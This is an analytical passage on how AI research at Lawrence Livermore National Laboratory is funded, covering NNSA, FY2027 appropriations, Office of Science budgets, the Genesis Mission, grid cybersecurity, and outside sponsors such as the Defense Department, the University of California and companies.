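The counterterrorism side also treats AI as a possible threat. In its FY2025 evaluation, NNSA praised an LLNS method for improving its understanding of AI-related risks but gave few details. The Department of Energy describes very similar work under a subprogram called Nuclear Threat Science, where researchers are applying a framework for assessing "how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability" and how AI affects threats to information security.

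DOE does not name the laboratories involved, so the connection to LLNL is an inference, but a fairly safe one given the similar descriptions and the size of LLNL's counterterrorism program.

DOE wants the framework to be "comprehensive, scalable, and repeatable". Repeatability matters because AI companies keep releasing new models, and NNSA needs to know whether a new model is more dangerous or the evaluators just asked different questions. A weapons laboratory has an unusual advantage in these evaluations because judging whether an AI system's answer would help someone build a bomb requires knowing how bombs work, and much of that knowledge is classified.

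This is AI safety research, but it differs from Kailkhura's LDRD project on robustness. Someone assessing nuclear misuse may worry more about a model that reliably gives correct answers than about an unreliable one.

LLNL's counterterrorism and counterproliferation funding would rise by $29 million (30%) in FY2027, to $127.4 million. AI can account for very little of that increase, because AI spending across NNSA's entire nonproliferation account would grow by only $0.9 million.

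### What Congress has done with the FY2027 request

The House Appropriations Committee was the first to act on the funding. On 20 May 2026 it approved a bill with $22.07 billion for weapons, 20% less than NNSA requested but about 8% more than in FY2026. The committee noted that NNSA had not yet committed $2.61 billion of its existing weapons money. The bill provides $2.08 billion for nonproliferation, 13% below the request and 12% below the FY2026 level.

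Both armed services committees were more generous, writing defense bills that would authorize the full nonproliferation request and roughly the amount NNSA requested for weapons. These bills do not provide money, however, so the House appropriators' figures are the better guide to what LLNL might receive.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee told NNSA to brief Congress on its use of AI in weapons design and stockpile work, and that House appropriators encouraged NNSA to share the laboratories' knowledge of tamper-resistant hardware with companies that make AI chips. Sharing that knowledge could be useful for AI security well outside the weapons program, but NNSA is not obliged to spend anything on it.

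The Senate took much longer over its spending bill. Picon (2026) reported in *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* that appropriators were still stuck in late July. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and described the release as a step toward completing the year's budget.

In the meantime, the House sent the president a bill to avert an October shutdown, according to the House Appropriations Committee. Stopgap bills usually limit programs to the previous year's funding rate and block new ones. If this one does the same, it would especially affect ASC's AI subprogram, which had no regular funding in FY2026. The pilot projects would then have to rely on what remains of the $115 million, which NNSA can use through FY2029.

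## Science programs, the Genesis Mission and outside sponsors

DOE's Office of Science pays for part of LLNL's civilian research. The office had $8.25 billion in FY2026, but DOE's laboratory tables assign well under 1% of that to Livermore. The difference between Livermore and other labs is especially large in advanced computing, the program with the most AI money in the office. For FY2027 the program requested $9.7 million for LLNL, compared with $291 million for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, $274 million for Lawrence Berkeley and $242 million for Argonne, which all run large computing facilities for it.

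### How science money reaches Livermore

The Office of Science funds laboratories in two main ways. Its program managers allocate money for continuing research, and they hold competitions in which LLNL's scientists, often with university partners, submit proposals that outside experts review.

The Department of Energy (DOE) cannot know who will win funding competitions when it writes its budget, so its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Volume 4* (2026) leaves $737 million of the Office of Science's FY2025 money, and $606 million of its FY2027 request, unassigned to any site. This may be one reason LLNL's own count of its Office of Science money is about twice DOE's. The budget tables are therefore a better guide to which work DOE wants to expand or cut than to how much LLNL will eventually receive.

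| Office of Science program | LLNL, FY2025 | LLNL, FY2026 | LLNL, FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | $33.0M | $29.4M | $6.0M |
| Fusion energy | $13.9M | $13.4M | $18.1M |
| Advanced computing | $3.2M | $3.2M | $9.7M |
| Nuclear physics | $2.7M | $2.4M | $2.5M |
| High energy physics | $1.4M | $2.2M | $1.5M |
| Basic energy sciences | $0.7M | $0.7M | $0.5M |
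| Accelerator research | $1.1M | – | – |
| Total | $56.0M | $51.4M | $38.2M |

LLNL's advanced computing funding would triple, and Los Alamos's would nearly triple. The most likely source of the increase is "computational partnerships", which pair mathematicians and computer scientists with researchers in other fields. Their national budget would rise by 38%, to $70.7 million. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* says the program seeks partnerships to build and use large AI models for science, energy and national security, which would suit a weapons laboratory.

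However, the program's core research in applied mathematics and computer science would shrink by almost a third, from $160.9 million to $109.6 million. That could hurt research on trustworthy machine learning, because DOE expects the program to develop methods to "benchmark, verify, and validate emerging AI capabilities", according to its *Crosscuts*. DOE says it would maintain its AI research, and the program's AI total would rise slightly, to $119.5 million, so the cuts may fall mostly on mathematics and computer science unrelated to AI. Even then, LLNL's scientists would probably find it easier to get money for applying AI with a partner than for studying why it fails.

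### The dispute over civilian science

Under DOE's budget request, biological and environmental research at LLNL would lose almost 80% of its funding in one year. The request would end DOE's atmospheric research and cut Earth system modeling by 76%. The remaining modeling would focus on "harnessing AI" and on the Genesis Mission, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026).

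Tri-Valley CAREs, a local environmental nonprofit, sees this as part of a wider turn toward weapons. It points out that nearly 90% of the FY2027 request for LLNL is for nuclear weapons activities, while science funding would fall by 32%. It concludes that preventing climate change, developing renewable energy and similar work "are no longer pursuits of this national lab".

The numbers are roughly right. Science funding would fall by 32% from its FY2025 level, or by 26% from FY2026. Weapons Activities would make up 89% of LLNL's DOE money, though this account also covers $579 million for fusion experiments and supporting construction. The group's conclusion goes too far, since the request still contains $38.2 million for science, and LLNL has other civilian sponsors. But the group has good reason to complain about the cuts to renewable energy. LLNL's funding from the DOE office that absorbed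 efficiency and renewables research fell from $20.3 million in FY2025 to $5.3 million in FY2026, and the request would eliminate it.

It is less clear that weapons work is taking money from science. LLNL's weapons funding would grow by $542 million and its science funding would fall by $13 million, so the science cut could pay for very little of the growth. The two also come from separate accounts. Weapons work would still take up more of the laboratory's staff and attention, which is probably what worries the group most.

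The White House defends the cuts by saying, in a summary that Zhang quotes, that the country can stop funding climate research and still stay competitive in the fields the administration favors, such as fusion, AI and quantum technology. This explains why fusion and computing would grow at LLNL, but it is a weak argument against the research that would end, because it does not address whether that research was useful or well done.

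Congress may not agree to the cuts, since it rejected similar ones for FY2026. The House Appropriations Committee's FY2027 bill would give biological and environmental research $800 million, about twice the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The Office of Science as a whole would get $8.53 billion, slightly more than in FY2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. LLNL's environmental scientists are therefore likely to lose much less than they would under the request.

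### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is DOE's effort to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data in one platform, and to train AI models and agents on the results. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. DOE's *Crosscuts* mistakenly dates the launch to November 2026, but Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities* (2025) had already described it by December 2025.

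Genesis draws on several budgets. The 2025 reconciliation law paid to start two central parts: a shared computing platform called the American Science Cloud and a consortium that builds AI models for science. The Office of Science also coordinates its own AI research under Genesis. That research came to $372.7 million nationwide in FY2026.

DOE invited interdisciplinary teams to compete for Genesis money by proposing new AI methods for a list of national challenges in science and technology. *The Genesis Mission*, an entry on the grant-listing site Grantable, lists the Office of Science and five energy and cleanup offices as the sponsors. NNSA is not among them, so the competition gives LLNL's scientists a way to fund AI work outside the weapons budget.

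DOE announced 278 first-phase awards at a summit in July 2026. LLNL leads 10 of the projects and contributes to 19 more, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. The laboratory is thus involved in about one project in ten, though it receives little of the Office of Science's regular budget.

The amounts for LLNL's projects are not public, but Grantable gives a range of $500,000 to $5 million per award. If that minimum applies to the first phase, the 10 projects LLNL leads are worth at least $5 million in total, and some of that money will go to partners. The first phase is meant to identify promising approaches, and larger sums may follow. In October DOE announced $159 million in second-phase awards and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

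Half of LLNL's 10 projects concern physics experiments or the equipment for them:

- combining data from different particle detectors
- simulating laser-driven particle accelerators
- building AI agents to run experiments at a network of laser facilities
- 3D-printing high-precision fusion targets
- analyzing data from the Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile, to study the universe's history

The other projects cover materials for computing, turbulence and clouds, proteins that contain metals, superconducting devices, and the performance of supercomputer programs. The project on clouds suggests that some Earth science research can still get federal money if it uses AI.

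None of the 10 is mainly about making AI reliable or secure. The Rubin project, which studies the cosmos, comes closest because the team wants "uncertainty-aware" methods that estimate how far off an AI result might be. If a model understates its error, cosmologists could mistake a random fluctuation for a discovery. Methods that work for this may also be useful in other fields.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* says its researchers emphasize "trust, validation and responsible use". Its examples partly support this. One team built AI agents that set up and troubleshoot supercomputer programs, while people guide and check the agents. In this work, the sponsor pays for a useful tool, and trustworthiness is a requirement the tool has to meet.

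Genesis also includes weapons work. LLNL describes Aires Tide, an NNSA demonstration of new ways to design flight test vehicles, as an early example of the mission in practice. LLNL contributes simulations and uses AI to optimize the payload, working with Sandia, Los Alamos and NNSA's Kansas City plant. A project can therefore count as part of Genesis without bringing new civilian money to Livermore.

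Some of the money for Genesis may come at the expense of other research. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. In its FY2027 request, however, the department explains part of the cut to mathematics and computing research as "the transition of some efforts to the Department-wide AI initiative". This gives the reports some support, but it is a plan for one program in a budget that Congress has not passed, so it does not prove that Gil's office has already diverted any funds.

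The Office of Science's overall AI spending would barely change under the request, at $370.4 million. AI's share of the office's budget would rise from 4.5% to 5.2% because the rest of the budget would shrink.

### The proposed AI and quantum office

DOE created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in late 2025 to oversee Genesis, and requested $1.2 billion for the office in FY2027. The request would more than double the department's AI spending, from $889 million to $1.97 billion. Excluding the new office, AI spending would fall by 13%, to $769 million.

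Little of the $1.2 billion would go directly to LLNL. Most of it would support three AI supercomputers (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) at Oak Ridge and Argonne, and some would pay for work on quantum computing. LLNL's researchers might get time on the new machines, but the laboratory already has its own supercomputer, El Capitan.

The administration wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law, which Zhang says was for hydrogen hubs. The House Science Committee describes it as money reallocated from the Office of Science. The first account is more convincing because the Congressional Research Service also traces the money to the infrastructure law.

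The House appropriators' bill contains nothing for the office, although Picon's *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (2026) describes the bill as a plan for a DOE more focused on nuclear weapons, AI and computing than ever before. The committee seems to have objected to the new accounts in general rather than to AI spending. It funded only two of the six accounts that DOE proposed, and those two mostly rearrange existing programs, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*.

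Congress gave the office no money in FY2026, and the stopgap for FY2027 would keep the government open only through 11 December 2026, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Until Congress passes a full budget or another exception, the office has to use other programs' money to coordinate Genesis.

### AI security for the power grid

DOE's cybersecurity office, which helps protect energy systems from attack, funds AI security more directly. Its AI-FORTS program runs a testbed for AI and develops AI tools to make energy systems more secure and reliable. DOE wants the program to do more in FY2027 to counter attackers who use AI.

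LLNL is a plausible participant in AI-FORTS, since DOE pays for it by funding laboratories directly, and LLNL received $42.8 million from the cybersecurity office in FY2025 and $22.8 million in FY2026. But DOE does not say which laboratories work on AI-FORTS. It is almost certainly a coincidence that LLNL received $33.7 million in FY2025 from the budget line that contains the office's AI work and that the office spent $33.5 million on AI nationwide that year. In FY2026 the two figures were further apart, at $14.5 million and $25.5 million.

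DOE says AI-FORTS would continue at a "slightly" lower level than in FY2025, but its table shows the cybersecurity office's AI funding falling by 47% over those two years, to $17.8 million. Either AI-FORTS would be spared most of that cut or DOE is understating how much AI-FORTS would lose.

### Work for other agencies

Agencies outside DOE can hire LLNL through Strategic Partnership Projects. The sponsor and the laboratory agree on the tasks and budget, and NNSA must approve the work before it begins. DOE's rules require the work to fit the laboratory's mission and not to compete directly with private companies. The sponsor normally pays the full cost, including a share of LLNL's overhead and the LDRD charge.

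In FY2025, LLNL received $380 million from the Defense Department, $17 million from the Department of Homeland Security and $51 million from other sponsors. In the LLNL figures, spending on Strategic Partnership Projects was $449 million, or 13% of operating costs, with Homeland Security counted separately.

The Defense Department therefore provides about 85% of this outside money. Given the size of its account, it is probably an important sponsor of AI at LLNL, but the laboratory's totals do not show what the department bought. An outside sponsor can fund AI research that no DOE program wants. It can also stop paying when its needs change, so a team that depends on one is less secure than a team with a regular DOE budget line.

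LLNL worked on cancer drugs with BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics, a drug company, and the National Cancer Institute's RAS Initiative, which studies a family of proteins that drive many cancers. LLNL contributed supercomputing and its drug discovery platform. The work resulted in three drug candidates. BBO-8520 and BBO-11818 target specific cancer mutations, while BBO-10203 blocks an interaction between two cancer-driving proteins without causing the high blood sugar that held back similar treatments.

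The drugs' Phase I trials mainly test safety, so they do not yet show that the drugs work. In its account, LLNL names the partners but does not report any payments between them.

### University of California grants

The University of California, a member of LLNS, also pays for AI research that involves the laboratory. In November 2024 it invited proposals for large AI projects with LLNL and Los Alamos. The university's *Artificial Intelligence Science at Scale* (2024) lists one planned award each in biology, materials, and simulations that combine several kinds of physics. The university told applicants to expect a budget of about $6 million over three years.

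A university professor had to lead each team, which needed members from at least three campuses and one or both of the weapons laboratories. LLNL's scientists could join only as co-investigators. The grants could not pay for classified research or for equipment at the laboratories, and the university wanted to give priority to students and postdocs.

LLNL can receive some of the grant money and charge overhead on it. But the university also expected the laboratories to contribute staff time, data or facilities, and told laboratory scientists to arrange funding with their own managers. LLNL may therefore gain more from the people and ideas a grant brings in than from the money.

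The university's call gives more attention to trustworthy AI than the list of LLNL's Genesis projects does. It invites work on reducing hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact), explaining how models perform and measuring their uncertainty. It also invites research on whether AI can predict rare disasters with a known margin of error. Each team still had to build its project around one scientific application, so a proposal purely about AI safety would not have qualified.

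The university funds its National Laboratory Fees Research Program with income it earns from managing the laboratories. The AI call reuses some of that program's rules, so fee income probably pays for these grants too. If so, a small part of the fee that NNSA pays LLNS returns to AI research, although the university chooses the projects.

### Companies

LLNL receives technology in most of its identifiable dealings with AI hardware companies. It has three SambaNova systems and a Cerebras machine, which uses a single chip the size of a silicon wafer. LLNL uses them to make its models more accurate and to handle growing amounts of data. It lists them among its own facilities, so it is probably a customer of both companies, though it does not give prices or terms.

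The government is clearly AMD's customer, since NNSA paid for El Capitan and its AMD chips. LLNL's FLASK team has also contributed to the AI software for those chips, and AMD can benefit from that work when it sells to other customers.

In its work with BridgeBio, LLNL supplied computing and AI software, and the company gained drug candidates that it can develop and sell.
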